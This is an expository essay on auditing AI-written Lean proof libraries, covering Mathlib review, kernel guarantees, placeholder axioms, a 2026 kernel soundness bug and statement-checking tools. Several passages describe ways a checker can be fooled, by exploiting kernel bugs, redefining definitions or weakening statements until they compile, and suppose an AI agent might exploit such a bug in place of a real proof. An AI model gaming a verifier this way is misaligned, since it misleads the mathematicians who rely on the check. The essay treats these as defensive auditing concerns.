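# Keeping machine-extended formal libraries legible to human maintainers

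## Proof assistants, their libraries and machine authors

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs, and the program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of its logic. Such programs have existed since the late 1960s. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) names Automath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Metamath, Mizar and Lean, and describes Lean as the most popular among mathematicians.

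Formal proof used to be slow manual work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres in three-dimensional space, took about 20 work-years and fills about 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI systems began to do work of this kind in days. In this practice, called autoformalization, an AI system reads a paper or textbook and writes the formal version. Much of the output goes into libraries, which are shared collections of formal mathematics, and some of these now hold millions of lines that hardly anyone has read. The computer still checks every proof, but people have to find things in a library, judge whether its definitions are the right ones, repair it and build on it. A checked proof is little help with this if they cannot follow the text around it.

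### Definitions, statements and proofs

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. Three lines of Lean are enough to show all of these:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ r : Nat, a = r + r
theorem isEven_double (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The top line defines a natural number *a* as even when there is a natural number *r* such that *a* = *r* + *r*. Below it is the theorem `isEven_double`, that *n* + *n* is even for every natural number *n*. The last line is the proof. Showing that *n* + *n* is even requires a suitable *r*, and the author uses *n* itself. It remains to show that *n* + *n* equals *n* + *n*, which follows from `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

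A definition fixes what a word means, so it is neither true nor false, but a badly chosen one gives every later theorem that uses the word an unintended meaning. A statement can be false and still be well-formed Lean, though Lean will never accept a proof of it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

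The kernel is the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type, which is roughly a specification of what would count as a proof, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. For `isEven_double`, it unfolds the definition of `IsEven`, substitutes *n* for *r*, and finds the same expression on both sides of the equation. If the author had given *n* + 1 instead, the two sides would have differed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

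Authors mostly write proofs with tactics, commands that compute or search for a proof automatically, and they increasingly let a language model write the whole text. Neither tactics nor language models have to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks the resulting proof just as it checks one written by a person. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), stresses in *Lean* that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and check it separately. Lean also has several independent kernels, according to de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, so users need not depend on a single one. A kernel only checks a proof against its statement. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn newcomers that a Lean certificate establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means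 what its reader thinks it means.

### What a library is for, and how it grows

A formal library lets authors build on existing results instead of starting from the axioms each time. Stating a theorem about compact metric spaces requires definitions of metric, topology and compactness, and proving it requires dozens of basic facts. Lean's website compares a mathematical library to the standard libraries of programming languages, which spare developers from rebuilding basic data structures for each application. Hales gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which an author can cite from the library without proving it again.

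Lean's main library, Mathlib, began in the summer of 2017, when developers split much of Lean's core library off into a separate repository. By the end of 2019 it had 73 contributors and 11 maintainers (The mathlib Community, 2020, *The Lean Mathematical Library*). Its contributors aim for an integrated library, in which algebra, topology and number theory all rest on the same definitions. The Archive of Formal Proofs, the large collection for Isabelle, works more like a journal and publishes separate entries by separate authors. Integration makes results easier to combine, but it also means that a change in one area can break proofs in others. Because contributors constantly generalise, rename and reorganise parts of Mathlib, somebody has to look after the whole. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) calls mandatory code review a key process for keeping the library coherent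 and teaching newcomers how to formalise well.

Suppose a contributor wants to add `isEven_double`. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* describes the process. The contributor copies the repository, makes the change on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the shared library. This immediately starts continuous integration (CI), in which the project's servers build the library with the change and run automatic tests on it. If the build succeeds, the proposal joins a review queue. Anyone may comment on it, and designated reviewers can recommend it, but only a maintainer can give final approval. A request for changes returns the proposal to its author, and the cycle starts again. After approval, a bot called bors builds the change once more in a merge queue and adds it to the master branch, the version that everyone else uses.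 Everything on master must compile, and none of it may contain `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

The proposal would fail because Mathlib already defines evenness, under the name `Even`, and already contains this fact about it. The kernel would accept a second definition of the same notion, and the automatic tests would probably pass too if the definition came with a line of plain-language description. Only a reviewer who knows the library would point out that the addition is a duplicate and would leave users with two names for one notion. This review is usually the only stage at which a person might consider whether a definition is the right one, whether a lemma is general enough, or whether it belongs in the library at all.

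Human review is slow. According to the guide, contributors should expect a first review within a few weeks, and just under 2,000 pull requests were open in September 2025. The guide's policy is also that contributors who use AI should understand and vouch for everything they submit, which limits machine-written additions to roughly the pace at which people can read.

### The change of scale

Other projects have dropped that limit. The best-known is Tau Ceti, a library built on top of Mathlib in which AI systems write and review all the mathematics and people decide what it should cover. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, measured it along with several other libraries by one method. They count a declaration, meaning one named item, for each theorem, definition, instance or type that an author wrote. (An instance records that some object has a standard structure, for example that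 the integers form a ring.)

| Library | Line-by-line human review | Lines | Declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | every contribution | 2,358,000 | 254,173 |
| Tau Ceti | little or none | 6,500,000 | 366,101 |
| CSLib Frontier (computer science) | little or none | 1,836,000 | 109,786 |
| Atlas (from mathematics textbooks) | little or none | 1,805,000 | 84,645 |
| FormalFrontier (44 smaller libraries) | little or none | 713,000 | 38,365 |

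Mathlib took nine years to reach its size. Lean's timeline dates the launch of Tau Ceti to July 2026, so that larger library was built in a few months. Most declarations deserve more than a minute of attention, but even at one minute each, a person working eight hours a day would need more than 760 working days to read all of Tau Ceti's.

On 4 November 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* puts its length at about 16 million lines and calls it the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics so far. In 2025, Baanen and colleagues gave 4.8 million lines for the Archive of Formal Proofs and 3.7 million for the Mizar library, each the product of decades of human work. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone runs to 13 million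 lines, which AI agents produced in 11 days. When Buzzard tried to compile it at Anthropic's request, his computer ran out of memory. According to Xena, it compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Line counts are a crude measure and somewhat overstate the machines' output. Tau Ceti has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib but less than one and a half times as many declarations. Editing can also shorten a proof a great deal. Hales reports that pruning cut an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Line counts can also include lines that hold no code. In November 2025, a member of the Lean community (2025) counted 1.93 million lines in Mathlib, of which only 1.25 million held code and the rest were comments and blanks.

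Counts of declarations also depend on what is included. An undated count on the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page gives 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, some 74,000 more items in total than Asher and Pellegrino count. Yet the page's count is probably older than theirs, since it lists 588 contributors where Hales gives over 700. Asher and Pellegrino leave out alternative names and everything that Lean generates automatically, which probably accounts for much of the gap. In October Hales put Mathlib at 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Together, the four AI-written libraries in the table have more than four times as many lines as Mathlib, but only about one and a half to two and a half times as many declarations, depending on whose count of Mathlib one uses.

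### What legibility is

A library is legible when a competent person can follow its statements, structure and purpose well enough to audit and change it. Legibility is easily confused with correctness, faithfulness and reusability. Here, a theorem is correct when the kernel accepts its proof. A formal statement is faithful when it means the same as the informal one. A declaration is reusable when other code can build on it without anyone revisiting its definition or proof.

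Even a small lemma can have some of these properties and lack others. If we rename the definition in the `isEven_double` example to `P17` and the theorem to `aux_4031`, and describe neither, the result is still correct and faithful, and any other file can still cite it. But a person who meets `aux_4031` in the middle of a long proof cannot tell what it is for. This is a nuisance with one definition, but it makes an audit hopeless when several hundred such definitions each depend on the last. A theorem that 6 + 6 is even has the opposite fault, because anyone can read it but it doesn't help someone who needs the result for 8.

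A theorem can also be correct without being faithful to the mathematics it is meant to express. In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 is provable for natural numbers because subtraction stops at zero. Baanen and colleagues list this convention among the common traps for newcomers. The theorem is correct, but it is unfaithful as a record of ordinary arithmetic. Conversely, a faithful statement with `sorry` in place of its proof has not been shown to be correct.

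Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is also legible, so any mathematician who reads Lean can quickly see that it fails to exclude zero. The same mistake could go unnoticed for years in a definition thousands of lines from the theorem. A legible statement can still be unfaithful to the intended mathematics, but a reader has a fair chance of noticing the error.

Some projects give up legibility on purpose. Tau Ceti's founders set a minimum standard of "correct, formal, and reusable", and leave curation, clarity and understanding to Mathlib and other human-maintained libraries. A proposal by the Lean developers Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin went further. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, says their "merely true" library would accept any AI-written mathematics that is proved, whether or not it is general, documented or free of duplicates.

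Experience so far suggests that making machine-written proofs legible can take a lot of work. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof on sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already working on. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group tried to clean up the generated code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. They then rewrote the proof, still with plenty of help from AI. This was only one project, using the models of early 2026, and nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so having a checked proof added little. A checked proof mattered much more for OpenAI's solution for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but they see little doubt that the result is right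 because a Lean proof came with it.

What can keep AI systems' additions auditable by people when the systems write faster than anyone reads? And does mechanical checking make such an audit unnecessary? If it does, the first question matters much less.

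## What acceptance by the checker certifies

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, which are statements Lean takes as true without proof. This guarantee depends on the axioms not contradicting one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel must also be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof that breaks the rules of the logic. Finally, somebody must have run the kernel on the code without that code interfering with the check. Acceptance does not establish that the formal statement faithfully expresses the intended claim.

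For a machine-written library that nobody has read, the guarantee is worth as much as for any other, provided that somebody tests the conditions.

### Placeholders and added axioms

Authors who have not finished a proof leave `sorry` in it for the time being. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls `sorry` a universal proof, because it closes any goal, true or false. Lean prints a warning at the theorem that contains it, but other theorems can then build on the gap:

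```
theorem gap (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n + 1 := by
  sorry
theorem zero_eq_one : 0 = 1 := gap 0
#print axioms zero_eq_one
```

The theorem `gap` states that adding 0 and adding 1 give the same result, and Lean accepts it because its proof uses `sorry`. The theorem `zero_eq_one` applies `gap` to the number 0, and its own text contains no `sorry`. The last line requests an axiom report, which lists every axiom used in the proof of `zero_eq_one` or in anything that proof cites, directly or indirectly. Here the report lists `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean inserts wherever an author writes `sorry`.

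An author can also add an axiom openly. The line `axiom shortcut : 0 = 1` is legal Lean, and it gives every theorem a short proof. Searching the files for `sorry` would miss this axiom, but the axiom report of any theorem that relies on `shortcut` would list it.

Lean's manual lists seven standard axioms, and ordinary mathematics in Mathlib needs three of them. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets an author treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. If the axiom report for a piece of pure mathematics lists any other axiom, the author should explain why.

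A theorem's axiom report can change even when nobody has edited the file. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's list of questions about any claim that Lean has checked a theorem to its website's own 26 Lean files. For a one-line theorem about even numbers, Lean 4.35.0 reported `propext` and `Quot.sound`, and Lean 4.36.0 reported `Classical.choice` as well. The newer release no longer had a basic fact the proof had used, and Lean automatically found a substitute whose proof uses choice. The theorem's meaning did not change, and neither did the meaning of the site's other theorems whose reports changed in this way. A report applies only to one version of Lean and the underlying libraries, so a maintainer who upgrades has to run it again.

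### Whether the logic is consistent

Hales's case for Lean's reliability begins with the worry that Lean's rules and standard axioms could in principle contain a contradiction. In 1901 Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves, which is an element of itself exactly if it is not. To avoid this contradiction, Zermelo wrote axioms for set theory that rule out such sets, and Russell proposed type theory, in which writing down the paradox is a syntax error. Lean uses a modern type theory, the calculus of inductive constructions.

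Most mathematicians learned set theory, and Hales reassures them by citing Werner's 1997 paper. It translates ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, into the calculus of inductive constructions, and translates a version of that calculus back into ZFC with some inaccessible cardinals added. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist.

Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, so if either is free of contradictions, the other is too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that a statement of second-order arithmetic has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this extended set theory. Second-order arithmetic is a language for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

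So a contradiction in Lean's logic would imply a contradiction in a set theory that mathematicians have studied for decades without finding one. This is about as much assurance as any foundation of mathematics can offer, but it covers only the logic on paper. The official kernel is a C++ program, and it can have bugs unrelated to the logic.

### Compiling a stranger's code

Lean files are not evidence that a theorem has been proved until someone compiles them. Compiling them is risky because they can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run during the build and write proofs or definitions. Tactics are a common example. When Buzzard received Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. According to Xena, nobody knows what AI-generated code will do, and in theory it could delete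 all of a user's files.

Hostile code could also tamper with the check. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, therefore separates honest proof attempts from possibly malicious ones. An honest author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes, whereas a malicious one may, for example, use a debugging option that skips the kernel. A careful build and an axiom report are reasonable protection against mistakes but weaker protection against deliberate deception.

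Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a check mark on the screen does not guarantee a valid proof. While testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6, the security firm's staff found a bug in the Lean function that extracts a substring. They used it to write a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, and the developers fixed it for version 4.34.

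The standard tool for code from strangers is comparator. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, first built it for competitions in which AI systems prove theorems. The user writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works in these steps:

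1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results into a format that it can read without running any of the solution's code.
2. It compares the two statements, together with every declaration that they use.
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms from a list that the user has approved.
4. It runs the whole solution through the kernel again.

The second step has to check the definitions as well as the theorem's wording. Suppose the challenge is to prove `IsEven 7`, which is impossible under the definition of `IsEven` in the previous section. A solution could redefine `IsEven` so that it holds for every number, and then prove a theorem that looks exactly like the one in the challenge. Comparator would find that the two definitions differ and reject the solution.

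The user still has to trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because code in the solution could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must also be secure, and the kernel must be correct.

Comparator is much weaker on challenges that leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver must supply a proposition, meant to be either "true" or "false", and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. But the solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation requires a further check of any such answer, possibly by a person.

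### The soundness bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository with a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians had been trying to settle it for nearly a century. Kumar's repository contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

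The proof was invalid. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kumar had produced it with AI assistance and that it exploited a bug in the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, the statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report and released a corrected version the same day.

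The fault was a missing check in the part of the kernel that handles new data types. Authors often define types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type from such a definition. Any parameter that played no part in the data itself dropped out during this step, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could hide an ill-formed expression in such a parameter and use it to derive a contradiction. De Moura classes this as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory, so it does not affect Hales's argument about the logic.

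Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered the bug, because the front end, which translates what an author types into what the kernel reads, checks the same expression and catches the error. The exploit used a metaprogram to bypass the front end and send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura considers this misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

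The release note in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator was no defence, because its last step relies on the same kernel. lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro is writing in Lean, was no defence either, because its code for these types follows the official kernel's. nanoda had the missing check, but the copy that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was already fixed in the current version. The bogus proof combined the two bugs by placing an expression that the old nanoda accepted where the official kernel did not check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

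Besides the fix, the developers added tests based on the exploit and made the kernel stricter about parameters. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found several more programming mistakes, and they fixed them all. The public website that runs comparator now uses nanoda by default and keeps it up to date.

This was one of several such bugs. Days earlier, the developers had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes it as less serious because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and because comparator was not vulnerable to it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for many years the Lean kernel had very few soundness bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and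 the number of known bugs briefly multiplied, in other proof assistants too.

An AI agent given a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug in the kernel instead of a proof. By December 2026, Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, had seen no agent attempt this unless somebody had asked it to. That is mildly reassuring, but such a case could be hard to notice because an agent that exploited an unknown bug would appear to have proved the theorem.

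### What a second checker adds

An independent checker runs different code from the official kernel. If the programmers of the two checkers made different mistakes, a false proof has to exploit a bug in each to be accepted by both. De Moura takes the Collatz affair as evidence that this works, since the exploit needed a different bug in each program, and one of those bugs had already been fixed. The practical advice is to keep both programs up to date.

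Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Isabelle does not need to store proofs, because its kernel provides one operation for each rule of inference and the rest of the program can obtain a theorem only by calling these operations. Lean stores a full proof object for each theorem, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

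The evidence since then is mixed. nanoda caught all the further bugs that Selsam's search found, so it would have stopped an attacker who used only those. But people found them by deliberately attacking the kernel, which does not quite answer Paulson, who asked for a case where a second checker had detected an error. A later release note in the Lean Language Reference describes a bogus proof that both nanoda and the official kernel accepted, although the developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. A second checker helps, but its mistakes are not fully independent of the first's. An auditor who receives only a stored certificate can at least run a third checker.

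Lean's developers have since turned to checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) presents `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its strictest mode uses four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, is written in Lean, and Claude wrote both the program and a proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent.

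This removes programming mistakes in the checker itself, the kind behind the Collatz proof. It does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to produce con-ron, a second version in Rust that goes through a different compiler, and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. Some circularity remains, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This would matter only if that proof contained an error that a bug in the official kernel let through.

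Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people turned to con-leche, according to Breitner.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and who can repeat the check

In August 2026, Claude wrote Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People contributed no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The proof follows Wiles and Taylor's argument from the 1990s and consists of 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps statements and proofs in separate files so that many agents can work at once without recompiling everything.

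Prove2Me compiles each proof separately and assumes that the statements the proof cites are true. Circular reasoning can therefore pass. If theorem A relies on theorem B, and B relies on A, both proofs compile even though neither theorem has been proved. This made a complete rebuild necessary. On the evening when the platform first marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the Claude agents advised the team to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

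Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built everything as a single Lean project a day later. That build fails if there is a `sorry` anywhere or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond the usual three. It also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. Comparator, which replayed the entire proof through the kernel, and a version of nanoda slightly modified to run faster then both accepted the proof.

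Buzzard repeated the build and the comparator run. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that both succeeded and that compiling took nearly 20 times as long as it does for Mathlib. Buzzard was a well-qualified outsider who had his own project to formalise the same theorem. But he had to borrow a large machine for the build from Anthropic, whose claim he was checking.

Anthropic reports that a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours. An eight-core desktop computer would need about three days, and it almost certainly wouldn't have enough memory. A university department or a determined individual could rent a suitable machine by the hour from a cloud company and repeat the check without Anthropic's help. Most mathematicians will rely on someone else's report that the build succeeded instead of running the checker at home. This is fairly safe, because the files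 are public and anybody with the hardware could expose a false report.

De Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines for a single theorem, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. At the speed of the Fermat build, a billion lines would take the 96-core machine more than two weeks. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to developments of this size. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would let a checker skip whatever has not changed since its last run.

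Often the obstacle is just that nobody has done the work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with some Lean code. According to the Xena blog a month later, people had yet to go through the basic tests for many of them, although nothing prevented it and Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

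## The statements and definitions a person must still read

Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem compiles, but it is false because, unlike Mathlib's version, it does not exclude 0. This particular error would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. An author or AI system that tried would get stuck and eventually recheck the statement.

A mistake that weakens a theorem is more dangerous than one that strengthens it, because a theorem that claims too much is often false, and the failure to prove it then reveals the mistake. A lecture in VIASM (2026), a mini-course in Hanoi, includes a bad translation of the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. The translation assumes that *p* is prime and that *p* = 4, and concludes that *p* is odd. No number meets both assumptions, so anything follows from them and Lean accepts the proof. An AI system that is allowed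 to change the statement until something compiles will tend to produce theorems that claim too little, because they are easier to prove than the real one.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separated the question of whether a text is a valid proof from the question of which theorem it proves. A machine can answer the first but not the second, which requires comparing a formal statement with an informal one. Pollack thought this was no harder than working out what a theorem says in an ordinary paper, but that depends on how many definitions the formal statement relies on.

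### Definitional dependencies

Pollack argued that a reader needs only the assumptions, the formal statement and the definitions that the statement uses "hereditarily", meaning directly or through other definitions, rather than the whole proof. These definitions are the statement's definitional dependencies. A reader can find them by starting with the definitions in the statement, adding the definitions those use, and repeating until no new ones appear.

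Here is a small library that leads up to Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime, with the proofs left out:

```
def Divides (d n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = d * k
notation:50 d:51 " divides " n:51 => Divides d n
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d : Nat, d divides p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
structure PrimeNumber where
  value : Nat
  isPrime : IsPrime value
def toNat (p : PrimeNumber) : Nat := p.value
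instance : Coe PrimeNumber Nat := ⟨toNat⟩
instance : LT PrimeNumber := ⟨fun p q => (p : Nat) < (q : Nat)⟩

def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | n + 1 => (n + 1) * factorial n
theorem factorial_pos (n : Nat) : 0 < factorial n := …
theorem exists_prime_factor (n : Nat) (h : 2 ≤ n) :
  ∃ q : PrimeNumber, (q : Nat) divides n := …
theorem no_largest_prime (p : PrimeNumber) :
  ∃ q : PrimeNumber, p < q := …
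```

Apart from the notation on the second line, these are ten declarations. The statement of `no_largest_prime` uses `PrimeNumber`, which uses `IsPrime`, which uses `Divides`. It also uses `<`, which has no meaning for a new type until someone defines it. Lean searches for an instance and finds the one marked `LT`, which compares two primes as natural numbers. That instance needs a coercion, an automatic conversion from one type to another, so Lean silently inserts `toNat`.

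The theorem has five definitional dependencies in this library, and only `PrimeNumber` appears in it by name. (It also depends on Lean's own natural numbers, with their order and multiplication.) The line that sets up the coercion is not one of the five, because the statement no longer refers to it once Lean has inserted `toNat`. The other three declarations, `factorial` and the two lemmas, are excluded because only the proof uses them. If the author had defined `factorial` wrongly, the proof might fail, but if Lean accepted the proof, the theorem would still mean the same thing.

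A mistake in the hidden parts could make the theorem trivial even though the definition of `IsPrime` still reads correctly. If the `LT` instance held for every pair of primes, `no_largest_prime` would follow by taking *q* to be *p* itself. If the second line ended in `Divides n d`, then `d divides p` would mean that *p* divides *d*, and a prime would be a number of at least 2 whose only multiples are 1 and itself. No such numbers exist, so the theorem would be trivially true, as a claim about every member of an empty collection.

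A theorem can be deliberately written so that its display misleads the reader. Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) prints a theorem from the proof assistant HOL Light that appears to state that a single number equals every number. The part that looks like "for every y, y" is the name of one variable, and the theorem means only that something equals that variable. Adams advises auditors to check how the system displays formulas, and to assume malice rather than rely on an innocent mistake being improbable.

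Real statements put a great deal into such hidden parts. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal proof about the convergence of Fourier series, which represent periodic functions as sums of waves. In its most general theorems, the short item `KernelProofData a K`, in square brackets, stands for a measure on the space, a lower bound on the number *a*, a family of functions and a condition on *K*. The theorems also use `dist_{x, r}` for a distance that depends on the choice of a ball in the space. These abbreviations make the theorems much easier to read once the reader has looked up what they mean.

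Assumptions need the same attention, because an axiom report does not list the ones that an author writes into the theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in quantum complexity theory where an automated tracker flagged a result that depended on `sorry`, and the team withdrew the change. They later turned the unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis. That was honest, since the theorem now has the form "if the premise holds, then …", but its clean axiom report no longer shows that the premise is unproved.

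### How much there is to read

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's AI system proved it in Lean, building on Tau Ceti. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 Tau Ceti files. Only about 5,600 of these lines hold the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet have.

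*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) distinguishes auditing one theorem from auditing everything its file imports, and from searching the whole repository for placeholders and added axioms. Someone who wants to know what the classification says can skip more than 240,000 lines, though someone worried about hostile code has reason to look at all of it.

Proving a theorem and stating it can differ enormously in length, and a long proof does not mean a long statement:

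| Theorem | Formal text | To read on top of Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million lines | one line |
| Carleson's theorem and its generalisations | 35,600 lines | 170 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | over 250,000 imported lines | about 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | statement only | over 10,000 lines |

The Hodge conjecture concerns the shapes that polynomial equations define. Its formal statement, proposed for a collection of conjectures that Google DeepMind maintains, runs to 10,000 lines because Mathlib lacks several of the notions involved. Some of those lines may be lemmas that an auditor could skip, so the comparison with the classification is rough.

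The last column leaves out Mathlib because people have reviewed its definitions and many others have used them. Pollack expected in 1997 that communities would build shared libraries, and that wide use would give confidence that the definitions mean what they should. Tau Ceti's definitions have not had this review or use, so every one that a statement depends on adds to the auditor's work. By this measure, a few hundred AI-written definitions are more work for an auditor than a million lines of AI-written proofs.

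Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much a person must still read for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs fill 20.6 megabytes. The files with the statements fill 55.6 kilobytes, or about a quarter of one per cent of the Lean text, but they contain 218 definitions for 38 theorems. Each file imports Mathlib and then defines the notions at issue afresh. One result, on hard problems about lattices of points, includes its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP.

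The statement on Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how far certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them, is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could get through it in an afternoon. At that pace, the classification would take about 25 afternoons and the Hodge conjecture about 45. They argue that certifying the Connes statement, rather than just reading it, would take days of work by a specialist in von Neumann algebras who is also fluent in Lean. Few people have both skills, and OpenAI's metadata lists the review status of the release as "agent-reviewed".

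### When the formal statement is a different one

OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 included 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13 per cent, Xena reports that the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem of its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalisations were incomplete. Still, a reader who learns that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

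The 13 per cent covers only statements that are missing altogether, which anybody can see by comparing the two texts. It is not an error rate for translation, because it doesn't measure how many of the other 252 statements have a subtle fault in a definition.

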